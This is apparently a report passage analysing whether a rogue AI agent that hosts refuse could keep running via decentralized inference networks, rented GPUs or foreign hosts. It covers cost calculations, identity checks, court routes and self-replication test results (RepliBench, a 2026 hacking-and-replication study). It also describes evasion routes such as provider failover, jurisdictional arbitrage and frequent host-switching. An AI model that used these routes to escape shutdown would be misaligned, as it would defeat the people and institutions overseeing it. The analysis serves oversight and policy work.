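An agent with cryptocurrency but no account at an ordinary host might try a decentralized network, which pools machines that belong to many owners. Supporters often claim that nobody can switch these networks off. The whitepaper of Bittensor, the largest such network by market value in 2025, advertises a censorship-resistant token and suppliers who can work anonymously anywhere in the world (quoted in Lui and Sun, 2025, *Bittensor Protocol*). But even if nobody can block the token, someone may still be able to withdraw a model.

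### Four questions about control

Whether a network is decentralized depends on four separate things: who owns the machines, who admits suppliers, who admits buyers, and who runs the gateway, the server that receives requests and passes them to suppliers. In a permissionless network, anyone may join as a buyer or supplier without an operator's approval, but many networks that accept any supplier still control who can buy.

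The table compares three networks. Petals is a research project in which volunteers share their GPUs. Chutes sells inference and is part of Bittensor. Darkbloom pays people who let it use their idle Macs. Eigen Labs' *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs* describes it as a public alpha.

| Network | Owners of the machines | Who admits suppliers | Who admits buyers | Who runs the gateway |
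|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | Volunteers | Nobody | Nobody | It doesn't need one |
| Chutes | Independent suppliers; outside companies for some models | Open to anyone whose machine passes the company's checks | The company | The company |
| Darkbloom | Individual Mac owners | Eigen Labs, after checking the hardware | Eigen Labs | Eigen Labs |

Darkbloom hides prompts from the owners of the Macs that run the models, but a coordinator matches each request to a machine. If the coordinator turned a customer away, that customer couldn't use the network, even if many Mac owners were willing to serve them.

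### Whole models on separate machines

In most commercial networks, each supplier runs a complete copy of a model, and a protocol assigns requests and pays the suppliers. Bittensor is divided into subnets, each a marketplace for one kind of AI work. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. The network regularly creates new units of its token, TAO. Each subnet's share is split 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. Bittensor's blockchain records scores and payments, but inference happens elsewhere.

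Chutes runs subnet 64. According to Chutes' *Security/Integrity*, a request takes this route:

1. The customer's program sends the request to Chutes' own server, which the company calls the network's "central validator and API server."
2. The server relays the request, encrypted, to a miner that has the right model.
3. The miner's machine runs the model and returns the answer.

The customer pays Chutes by card or in cryptocurrency, and the miner earns TAO.

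Under Chutes' terms of November 2026, models without hardware protection may run on an outside company's inference platform instead of a miner's hardware. A customer who uses one of these models through a "decentralized" service may therefore get an answer from an ordinary host.

These networks can offer large models. In April 2026, Chutes sold access to more than 50 open models, including GLM-5, according to Own Your Mind's *Chutes*, an unsigned blog article. Phala offers a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (*DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). Running a model that size takes a group of data center GPUs, so few people can supply a network's largest models, even if the network accepts anyone.

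### One model split across many machines

Petals lets people run a model that is too large for any one of their machines. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, and each Petals server holds a few consecutive layers. *Petals* (2022) describes how the user's program finds a chain of servers that together hold all the layers. The program sends the first server a list of numbers representing the latest token. Each server runs its layers and passes the result on, and the program uses the final result to choose the next token, then repeats the process with that token.

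The intermediate results are only a few kilobytes per token, so extra bandwidth helps little. Delay matters more, because the chain of servers has to finish one token before it can start the next. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023), Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues split Llama 2 70B across three servers. With almost no network delay, they generated 2.29 tokens per second, and cutting the bandwidth by 90% made no difference. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds reduced the speed to 1.57 tokens per second.

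A short calculation gives the same result. With n servers, each token needs n + 1 one-way trips, including the trip to the first server and the trip back from the last. If the computing takes c seconds and a round trip takes d seconds, then:

time per token = c + (n + 1) × d/2

Here c is 1/2.29, or 0.437 seconds. Four trips of 0.05 seconds bring the total to 0.637 seconds, which is 1.57 tokens per second.

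Larger models need longer chains. GLM-5's 744 gigabytes of parameters would fill at least 31 consumer GPUs with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each GPU were in a different home and the delays were the same, the 32 trips would take 1.6 seconds per token, not counting computation. The agent in the earlier example writes 1,000 tokens per step, so one step would take about 27 minutes. Storing the parameters at half the size would roughly halve the delay.

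Measured speeds over long distances were also low. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 14 servers across Europe and North America at 0.83 tokens per second. That is about 72,000 tokens a day, while a very active agent might write 5 million. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* claims up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B, or about half a million a day. The largest model it lists is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, which is far behind the models that agents use now.

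Later work has looked for ways around the delay. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions EdgeShard, which calculates where to put each part of a model, and exo, which links consumer devices. The paper splits a model between a user's device and one cloud server. It uses speculative decoding, in which software uses little compute to guess several tokens and the full model checks them all in one pass. If an average of three tokens were accepted per pass, the 1.57 tokens per second in the earlier test could rise to as much as 4.7. However, this setup connects one user to one cloud server, so it doesn't provide a public pool that a refused agent could join.

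Petals copes well with servers that drop out. The user's program keeps a copy of what it sent to each server, so it can bring a replacement up to date without starting again. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a small model with 1% of transfers failing. Their method produced 2.17 tokens per second over 1,024 tokens, while the usual method, which restarts after each failure, didn't finish within an hour. If one volunteer refused to serve an agent, the agent's program could treat the refusal as a failure and switch to another server. The model would become unavailable only if so many volunteers left or refused that the remaining servers couldn't hold all its layers.

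### How networks check their suppliers

A stranger paid to run a model has a reason to cheat. *NanoZK* (2026) describes suppliers who run a cheaper model than they advertise, lower the model's precision, or return a stored answer. Ordinary hosts can do the same, but they risk losing their reputation and customers, which an anonymous miner may not have.

One way to check an answer is to run the model again. This can be much faster than producing the answer, because the checker already has the whole text and can process its tokens together. In the test with three servers, Llama 2 70B processed an existing 128-token text at about 45 tokens per second but generated new text at 2.29. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses this difference and claims to check answers for about 1% of the cost of inference. With NanoZK, the supplier instead attaches a cryptographic proof that it ran the promised model. A regulator,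 an auditor or the customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Chutes checks its miners in several ways. Its software attaches a code to each token that depends on the exact version of the model. Its server also requests a fingerprint of a random part of the model's file, to detect miners who have swapped in a cheaper model. Timed calculations test whether a miner has the GPU it claims to have. Chutes says it immediately removes any miner that fails. These are the company's own claims, and outsiders can't fully test them because some of the checking software is closed-source.

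Phala relies on confidential computing, the hardware isolation described earlier. Its protection failed in autumn 2026, when an attacker got into a server handling requests from OpenRouter. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware protection worked, but an attacker exploited a flaw in the software inside the protected environment. These attacks threatened the privacy of prompts more than the accuracy of answers, but they show that a certificate of what a machine is running is useful only if the software is safe and the operator has turned the protection on.

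Payment can also fail to reward good work. Lui and Sun analysed all 64 Bittensor subnets active up to February 2025. Miners' rewards correlated at 0.5 to 0.8 with their stake (the TAO they had locked up), but at only 0.1 to 0.3 with the scores validators gave them. The researchers work for FLock.io, which also develops decentralized AI. Bittensor changed its reward system the day after their data ended.

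Verification affects who can refuse an agent, because someone has to run the checks and expel suppliers that cheat. At Chutes, the company does this, which gives it a reason to keep control of the gateway. VeriLLM and NanoZK are meant to let outsiders run the checks. If such methods became efficient and reliable, a network could manage its suppliers without a central company, but it would also lose the party best able to refuse an agent.

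### How much the networks serve

Chutes advertises "trillions of tokens per month." Own Your Mind reports that its team claimed 160 billion tokens a day, while OpenRouter's public data showed about 6.8 billion in April 2026, down from a peak of 42 billion in February. Direct customers could account for the difference, but Chutes hadn't published data to settle the question. Miller reports that OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month to 11 November 2026, most of Phala's traffic.

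The table converts these volumes into very active agents, each of which needs about 255 million tokens a day in the earlier example.

| Measure | Tokens a day | Equivalent in very active agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chutes, its own claim | 160 billion | 627 |
| Chutes through OpenRouter, April 2026 | 6.8 billion | 27 |
| Phala through OpenRouter, to 11 November 2026 | 40–75 billion | 157–294 |

These figures measure traffic, not capacity, so either network may have had room for more. But they are far below the 2.55 trillion tokens a day that ten thousand such agents would need. A small population of agents could run on one of these networks, but a large one would probably have to buy tokens elsewhere too.

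Chutes' capacity also depends on a subsidy. Own Your Mind cites an estimate by Pine Analytics that customers paid $1.3 million to $2.4 million a year, while the subnet received TAO worth about $60 million. Bittensor halves the amount of new TAO about every four years and first did so in December 2025, so the next cut is due around the end of 2029. A fall in TAO's price could shrink the subsidy sooner. Pine estimated that without the subsidy, Chutes would have to charge about $1.41 per million tokens to break even, compared with the $0.88 that the host Together AI charged for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Ordinary customers might leave at that price, but an agent refused by other hosts might pay it.

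The Token Arena registry by Gao and colleagues also lists Akash and io.net as decentralized providers. Little independent evidence exists of how much inference either sells. *Bittensor und TAO*, from the Swiss crypto news site CVJ.CH, describes Akash as a supplier of computing power rather than of models, which makes it closer to a machine rental service than to a host.

### Who could refuse a buyer

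Chutes can refuse a buyer much as any other host can. In April 2026, Own Your Mind found no legal entity behind Chutes. By November, Chutes's terms named Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware corporation, which a court could order to act. The company may suspend a key or close an account, and it reviews credible reports of abuse but accepts no duty to monitor. An outside company that serves one of Chutes's models can require Chutes to suspend a customer's access to that model.

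Chutes may know little about a customer, since the documentation for its programming tools describes registering with a Bittensor wallet, which doesn't reveal a name. The company can still revoke the account's keys. Its hundreds of independent miners have much less power over individual buyers, so they don't each act as a separate check on an agent. They get their requests from Chutes' server, and those running a protected model can't read the prompts.

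Phala can also exclude customers. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reported that the company banned the accounts involved after an attacker altered other customers' virtual machines in June 2026. The attack was on Phala's own service, so the case provides little evidence of how the company would respond to an agent that harmed somebody else.

Bittensor has powerful insiders. CVJ.CH reports that the Opentensor Foundation controls the process that adds new blocks to the blockchain. Lui and Sun found that in the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. The foundation and the wealthiest wallet holders could probably disrupt payments to miners, but they would find it harder to stop one agent because the blockchain doesn't show which customer a miner is serving.

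Other companies could put pressure on a whole network:

- A domain registrar could suspend the address that customers' programs use, probably after a court order. The network could move to a new address, but every customer would have to find it.
- Cryptocurrency exchanges could stop trading TAO. Miners would then struggle to turn their rewards into money for electricity, though some might keep working for weeks.
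- Intel and Nvidia supply the certificates that Chutes uses to check protected machines. If they stopped vouching for those machines, the checks would fail.
- An app store could remove a network's chat app, which would hardly affect an agent that uses the API.

Each of these steps would also hurt legitimate customers, so a company would need a much stronger reason to take one than Chutes would need to close a single account.

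### If the main gateway closed

Phala lost its main gateway in November 2026, when OpenRouter removed three hosts over the prompt thefts described earlier. Network Security Magazine notes that OpenRouter didn't identify the hosts. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* lists them as Phala, Together AI and Novita, while Miller names Phala, Atlas Cloud and GMI Cloud as the apparent three. The evidence on Phala is clearer, because Miller's traffic data show that OpenRouter sent it nothing after 11 November. Phala lost most of its business almost at once, but its machines still existed and OpenRouter's customers could use other hosts, so removing a supplier from a gateway harms the supplier much more than it harms an agent that was using it.

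If Chutes' gateway closed, an agent couldn't send requests directly to the miners, because their inference software accepts only signed requests from the validator. The miners also get their software through Chutes' registry, and protected machines will start only software that Chutes has signed. The GPUs would still work, but the service would stop until somebody built a replacement.

If Chutes shut down, a new operator might be able to revive the service. Chutes describes its validator code as public, although Own Your Mind reported in April that it was private. The new operator would have to replace the closed components, persuade miners to install different software, set up payments and attract customers. During that time, an agent that relied on Chutes would be idle unless it could switch to an account at another host.

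Petals has no company gateway to close. If somebody shut down its public chat website, programs that connect directly to volunteers' servers would keep working. But Petals is too slow for a very active agent and doesn't list any recent large model.

A network could in principle combine Petals' openness with the speed of whole models on single machines. Buyers would choose suppliers from a public list and pay them directly, and anyone could check the answers. Each supplier would then make its own decision about an agent. CVJ.CH gives a limit of 192 miners per Bittensor subnet. If that many suppliers each refused the agent with 99% probability, independently of each other, the chance that at least one would serve it would be:

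1 − 0.99¹⁹² ≈ 85%

If the suppliers couldn't read prompts or recognise buyers, they would refuse far less often than that. It would be very hard to shut an agent off through such a network, but the network would need a reliable way to check strangers' work without a central company. Until one exists, an agent that has been refused service may find the miners' hardware more useful than the network, because the owners can also rent out whole machines.

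## Rented GPUs as a fallback

If every host and router refused an agent, it could still rent a machine with enough GPUs, download the weights and run the model itself. But the rent is the same however much the agent uses the machine, and the owner can take the machine back.

### How much memory a large model needs

A model with one trillion parameters takes 1 terabyte (TB) of memory at 8 bits per parameter and half that at 4 bits. The software also needs working memory, mostly for a cache of text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to reprocess an agent's whole history at every step.

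Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 1.04 trillion parameters. According to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, its 4-bit version is 594 gigabytes (GB) because some parameters stay at higher precision. Running it takes about 640 GB of memory, according to vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K2.6*. A server with eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 GB, which leaves nearly 490 GB free. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, estimates that a history of 256,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts, takes about 20 GB at this precision. The server could therefore hold about 24 histories of that length, or many more short ones.

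At 8 bits, the weights alone would fill most of the server's memory. Eight H100s, an older type of GPU, have only 640 GB in total. Hyperstack, another GPU cloud, calls eight H100s the smallest practical setup for briefly testing K2.6. GLM-5 would fit more comfortably, since its 744 billion parameters take up 372 GB at 4 bits.

The newest models need more hardware. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB at 4 bits. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends two eight-GPU servers to run it on H200s.

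### When renting becomes cheaper than buying tokens

In June 2026, an H100 cost about $2 to $4 an hour at specialist GPU clouds, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *Cheapest H100 rental per hour* (2026), so eight cost about $11,500 to $23,000 for a 30-day month. In late November, an H100 was still in that hourly range at $2.95, but an H200 cost $6.88, a B200 $9.52 and a B300 $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Advertised prices can be higher than what renters actually pay. In mid-October, actual H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

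We can compare these rents with token prices using the very active agent from the earlier example, which makes 5,000 steps a day with 50,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens per step. OpenRouter's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) listed the model in June at $0.68 per million prompt tokens and $3.41 per million output tokens. At those prices, a step would cost 3.7 cents and the agent would spend $187 a day. If 90% of each prompt were repeated text billed at a tenth of the prompt price, a step would cost 1 cent and the daily total would be $49.

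The table shows how many such agents would have to share a server before renting it cost less than buying their tokens.

| Server for Kimi K2.6 | Rent for 30 days | Agents, no discount | Agents, with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | $16,992 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Four B300s | $31,248 | 5.6 | 21.1 |
| Eight H200s | $39,629 | 7.1 | 26.8 |

For eight H200s, the break-even volume is about 54 billion tokens a month without the discount and 205 billion with it.

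A server also has to be fast enough to process that much text. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* found that running the larger K3 on typical agent tasks cost $0.11 per million tokens on B300s that each cost their owner $2.26 an hour. That implies each GPU processed about 20.5 million tokens an hour, so eight B300s could serve about 15 very active agents if their mix of new and repeated text were similar.

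Those eight B300s would cost $2,083 a day to rent. OpenRouter's *Kimi K3* (2026) shows that customers of the model's busiest host pay an average of 41 cents per million prompt tokens after discounts, and $15 per million output tokens. Running a very active agent on that host would cost $178 a day, so renting would become cheaper at 12 agents. The same agent would cost $83 a day on the cheapest of the larger hosts, so renting would break even only at 25 agents, more than the server could handle. A renter pays nearly five times what the chips cost their owner, which makes it hard to undercut a host that owns its GPUs.

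The wrong type of GPU can make renting too expensive to be practical. SemiAnalysis measured K3's cost on H200s at $4.85 per million tokens, 44 times as much as on B300s.

An agent that every host has refused can't buy tokens, even when they are cheaper than renting GPUs. If it were alone on eight H200s, it would pay $1,321 a day for work that used to cost $187, or $49 with discounts. The earlier example's agent, which earned $300 a day, could afford the server for less than six hours a day, if it could rent by the hour. A small population of agents is therefore worse off renting GPUs than in the token market, where one small host could be enough to keep it running.

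### Using a model that fits on one GPU

Such an agent could switch to a smaller model. At 4 bits, Llama 3.3 70B takes up about 35 GB and fits on a single H100, which rents for $2,124 a month. The program by He and colleagues found a host that sold the same model for $0.21 per million tokens. At that price, the month's rent would buy about 10 billion tokens, enough for 1.3 very active agents. Renting could cost less than buying tokens for two such agents, if one GPU could keep up with both. In June, H100s were available for as little as $0.95 an hour on Vast.ai, a marketplace where many owners rent out their machines, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev. At that rate, or $684 a month, renting would cost less even for one very active agent.

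The agent would lose some ability. In tests by He and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, which fits on one GPU, did about as well in mathematics as DeepSeek-V3.1, a model roughly 25 times its size. It trailed by about seven points in coding and slightly more in general knowledge. Such a gap could grow much larger over hundreds of steps.

Newer small models have reduced this loss, and a larger model isn't always better. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* describes a model with 119 billion parameters that runs on one B200 at 4 bits, though with less room for context. In a test of self-copying described below, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters outperformed an earlier one with 122 billion.

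### Who rents out the machines

The 2024 proposal for know-your-customer checks, which would have covered rented GPU machines, never took effect, so American companies mostly decide for themselves how much to ask customers about their identity.

| Supplier | Identity checks | Supply of eight-GPU servers | Who can end the rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds | AWS verifies an email address and phone number | Standard product, but expensive | The cloud |
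| Specialist GPU clouds | Vary by company | Often sold out in early 2026; some large ones no longer rent single servers | The cloud, or the main tenant if the machine is sublet |
| Marketplaces such as Vast.ai | Set by the platform | Depends on what owners offer | The platform or the machine's owner |

The AWS entry comes from UK AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests whose simulated AWS sign-up includes both steps. An email address and a phone number are much weaker evidence of identity than a passport. Individual renters have also reported getting eight-H100 servers elsewhere without an identity check, but a few anecdotes don't show how common this is.

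GPU sellers may identify more customers through payment terms than through sign-up forms. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists AWS's prepaid blocks of eight H100s at $47.76 an hour, which comes to about $34,000 for 30 days. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that specialist clouds rent most of their machines on contracts of six months or longer and can now negotiate larger prepayments. At March's price of $2.35 an hour per GPU, a one-year contract for eight H100s would cost about $165,000, with a typical 25% prepayment of about $41,000. A company selling such a contract would normally want to know who was signing it.

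Marketplaces such as Vast.ai probably require the least from short-term renters, but if the marketplace did nothing about an agent, the owner of the rented machine could still unplug the machine. The owner might not know there was a problem, though, and the agent could look for another machine on the same platform. A machine with eight matching GPUs would be harder to find than one with a single GPU.

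### What the machine's owner can see

An agent that moves from a host to a rented machine still depends on a supplier that can refuse it, but the new supplier knows less about what the agent is doing. The machine's owner doesn't routinely handle the prompts. It could try to inspect the disk or memory, but confidential computing could prevent that. To the owner, a server running a rogue agent's model day and night looks much like one running a startup's customer service program.

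A complaint might still reach the company renting out the GPUs. If the agent's program runs on the same machine as the model, the network address a victim reports leads investigators directly to the company, which can stop both the program and the model at once. If the program runs elsewhere, the company may never hear about the complaint.

Ending a rental can do more damage than closing an account at a host. If twenty agents shared one server, they would all stop together, and the population might lose any prepaid rent. But the agents' files may be stored elsewhere, and anyone can download the weights again, which would take about 80 minutes for the 594 GB of K2.6 at one gigabit per second. Finding another server could take much longer, depending on how many are free and whether their owners have heard about the agent.

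### Tests of whether agents can do this

These calculations assume that the agent knows how to rent a server and run a model on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, created RepliBench to measure the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, getting money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping access to those machines.

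The tests take place in a closed environment with simulated services. UK AISI tested seven leading models in its first study. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or in nine when only the hardest versions counted. The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. None passed the simulated know-your-customer check, though the institute expected better image generators to change this.

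The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping access. UK AISI still considered them unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without being noticed. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate itself spontaneously.

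Success at separate tasks can overstate an agent's chance of completing all of them. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. With an open-weight model, it doesn't have to steal the weights, which removes one stage and raises the chance to about 22%. An agent that could try again after a failure would do better, unless the failure led somebody to close its account.

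A later paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), tested the whole sequence at once, but with stolen computing power instead of rented machines. Researchers told agents to break into deliberately vulnerable laboratory servers and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Runs that produced a working copy |
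|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% |

Claude and GPT are closed models, so they copied Qwen's weights instead of their own. Newer versions did much better than older ones. Opus 4.5, released three months before Opus 4.6, managed only 16%, and Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model went from 0% to 13% in one generation. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B took 2 hours and 41 minutes to make a chain of three copies on machines in different countries, with no human help after the first instruction.

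Refusals greatly lowered the success rate of some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of the 124 runs. But retraining can remove these refusals, so they offer little protection against anyone who releases such an agent on purpose.

The results are strong evidence that current agents can install and start a model, which was among their weakest skills in the institute's 2025 tests. They are weaker evidence of what an agent could do after its hosts refused it, because *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* used servers with a single easy flaw and no defences, and the agents were following instructions. The agents also didn't have to earn money, pass an identity check, or keep a copy running for weeks while somebody tried to remove it.

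### Whether a funded agent could be denied computing power

An agent with enough money needs only one provider willing to rent it a GPU machine, and providers include many small owners as well as large companies. It could also get a person to rent the machine for it, and that person could pass even a strict identity check. Governments could require checks at every cloud they regulate, but many GPUs already belong to people and companies that aren't on any register. If this argument is right, refusals can make computing power more expensive for the agent but can't stop it from getting any.

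The strongest objection is that GPUs are scarce, so a rogue agent has to outbid legitimate companies for them. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that short-term rentals were sold out for every type of GPU. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none available. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits when customers worry about shortages. But prices also suggest that demand stayed high. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rental prices had risen 160% since January for H200s and 120% for B200s.

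Renting a single server may still be possible even when GPUs are scarce. In October, EconoTimes counted 36 advertised H100 prices from 34 providers, although an advertised price doesn't guarantee that a machine is available. A shortage also gives sellers less reason to accept a suspicious customer, because someone else will rent the machine.

Upkeep is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, because developers now publish working setups and recent agents are good at following them. The agent still has to install the right software, notice when it fails and keep paying the rent. Small mistakes can ruin a model's tool calls, as the early problems with Kimi K2 on vLLM showed. An agent whose only model has stopped can't repair it, so it would need a second machine, another program or a person to restart the model.

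Buying GPUs would end the dependence on a rental company but create other problems. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports a price of $16,000 for Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, up from about $8,565 in March 2025. For $16,000, one could rent an H100 for about seven and a half months. The buyer also has to pay for electricity and maintenance, and an agent would need somebody's help to install the GPU.

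How much these obstacles matter depends on how many agents there are. A lone agent with little money could probably afford only a small model, or a large one for a few hours a day. Ten thousand very active agents running K3 would need about 650 servers, with 5,200 B300s in total, at a cost of roughly $1.35 million a day. They would have to rent these in a market where SemiAnalysis had trouble finding 64 GPUs, and a buyer that large would attract attention. A group of about a dozen agents with $60,000 a month would be much harder to stop, because they could all run on one server and would look like any other small customer to the company renting it out.

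## Hosts in different jurisdictions

The companies described so far mostly decide for themselves whether to refuse an agent. A government can order them to refuse one, but its orders have little force abroad, and these companies and their machines operate in many countries. An agent refused in one country might therefore find a seller in another. Jurisdictional arbitrage means arranging an activity to fall under the law of the country that treats it most leniently.

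The chip trade is a real example. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of American AI chips as Chinese companies rented time abroad on the chips they couldn't legally buy, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centers abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027.

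Most inference requests that cross a border probably do so because the router picked a cheap, working host whose GPUs happen to be in another country, such as Malaysia. One test for arbitrage is whether the customer would have picked the same host if both countries had the same laws. Failover makes the two cases harder to tell apart. If an American host refuses an agent and the router retries the request in Singapore, the agent has changed jurisdictions without anybody intending it, and investigators face the same border as if the move had been deliberate.

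### Where the hosts are

LLM Gateway's *Legal information* lists the 45 providers that the router offered in August 2026. It places the headquarters of 29 in the United States, nine in China and six elsewhere, and gives no location for the remaining one. Some companies appear more than once, and some sell only closed models. The table shows some of the providers that sell open-weight models.

| Host | Headquarters | Company that signs the contract | Where its machines run |
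|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | United States | Deep Infra Inc. | Not specified |
| Together AI | United States | Together Computer, Inc. | Not specified |
| Fireworks AI | United States | Fireworks AI, Inc. | Not specified |
| Novita | United States | Novita Inc. | Not specified |
| Mistral | France | Mistral AI | Not specified |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Alibaba Cloud US LLC | Singapore (default), Frankfurt, Virginia, Beijing |
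| DeepSeek | China | Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. | Not specified |
| Zhipu AI | China | Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd. | Not specified |
| MiniMax | China | Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. | Not specified |

The list gives no processing region for 41 of the 45 entries, so a customer usually can't tell from it which country's police could physically reach the machine. Four of the nine Chinese companies contract through a "Pte. Ltd.", the usual form of a private company in Singapore. They may have ordinary commercial reasons for this, such as taking foreign payments. The contracting company can also depend on the buyer's location, and the list reflects LLM Gateway's billing location.

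LLM Gateway also records whether it forwards a safety identifier, a code that lets a provider tell one of the router's customers from another. It forwards one for only five entries, which belong to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the hosts in the table gets one. If a court ordered one of these hosts to refuse a particular LLM Gateway customer, it would need the router's help to find that customer's requests.

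### Choosing a country

Customers can keep their requests in one region if they ask. OpenRouter's *In-Region Routing* describes separate addresses for the United States and the European Union, each with a subset of the models. A company can also require a region for a team or an API key, and OpenRouter then rejects covered requests sent to any other address. The restriction applies to where the machines are, so it doesn't necessarily exclude a foreign company with a data center in the region.

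OpenRouter lets customers exclude hosts that may train on their prompts. LLM Gateway lists DeepSeek's own API as training on customers' data, so a customer who uses OpenRouter's setting might lose access to that API but still reach DeepSeek's models through American hosts.

By default, the customer doesn't choose the host's country. Isshiki warns that prompts may go to hosts the customer didn't expect, including Chinese ones, unless the customer fixes the destination. Fixing it protects the customer's data but does little to contain an agent, because whoever controls the account can change the setting.

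### One request in four countries

Suppose an American router sends an agent's requests to a Singapore-based host that runs the model on GPUs in Malaysia, and nobody knows where the customer is. The times below are rough estimates based on how courts handle other urgent cases.

| Party | Who could order it to stop | Legal route | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | A US federal court | Temporary restraining order | Days, with good evidence |
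| Host | Singapore's courts or government | Injunction, or a direction to restrict the account | Days if the case starts in Singapore; months if it starts abroad |
| Owner of the GPUs | Malaysia's courts or police | Injunction, or a warrant to seize the machines | Days if the case starts in Malaysia; months if it starts abroad |
| Customer | Nobody yet | Depends on the country | Unknown |

The American order is probably the easiest to get. A victim or the Justice Department can sue unidentified defendants, and a judge can issue an order before hearing from them. Under the All Writs Act, the judge can also require a third party to help carry it out. Microsoft used this kind of lawsuit in 2010 against a network of hijacked computers called Waledac, and the company that runs the .com registry cut off 277 internet addresses within days. A similar order could make the router close the agent's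 account, but it wouldn't affect any account the agent had directly with the host in Singapore.

An order in Singapore could cover both routes if the host could recognise the agent. Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 lets the government direct online services to restrict accounts it suspects of scams or malicious cyber activity. But Parliament designed the Act for accounts that communicate with people in Singapore, and it may not cover a customer who only buys tokens. For such a customer, a court injunction would be the safer option.

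Malaysian police can seize computers with a warrant if they suspect a computer crime. Seizing a host's GPUs to stop one agent would also affect the host's other customers, who share the same GPUs. It might not stop the agent either, because the host could move the agent's requests to machines in another country.

The customer is the hardest to find. Aubakirova and colleagues used billing location in their OpenRouter study because locations based on network addresses are typically imprecise or anonymized. A billing address leads to the payer, who may be the victim of a stolen card. If nobody controls the agent any longer, a court could identify its former owner and still find nobody able to obey an order to stop it.

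### How long cross-border requests take

An American court order has no automatic effect in Singapore or Malaysia. Prosecutors normally have to use mutual legal assistance, a procedure in which one government asks another to gather evidence or take other legal steps on its behalf. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from other countries. The figure is old, and Asian governments may respond faster or slower.

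In the ten months that the authorities waited for an answer, a very active agent would spend about $78,000 at the earlier price of about $260 a day. If it changed hosts once a week, it would move 43 times, and the authorities would receive information about an account it had abandoned long before.

Governments can agree on a faster process, as they have in the EU. Since August 2026, an authority in one EU country can order a service provider in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Foreign companies that offer covered services in the EU must name someone there to receive these orders. But the rules cover data-processing services only if storage is a defining part of the service, so a host that promises zero data retention could argue that the rules don't apply to it.

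These deadlines and averages are also mostly for obtaining evidence. A government that learns a customer's name after ten days still has to get the account closed. The quickest way may be to send the evidence to the host's abuse team and ask it to suspend the customer, since the host's contract usually lets it do so without an order.

### The United States, the European Union and China

The three largest regulators differ most on identity.

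| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for token buyers | No general duty | No general duty | Required for many public services in mainland China |
| Power to order a suspension | Courts; the Treasury, through sanctions | National courts; the Commission can restrict a developer's model | Regulators, without a court order |
| Reach over foreign companies | Chips, payments and sanctions | Companies that sell in the EU | Can block foreign services inside China |

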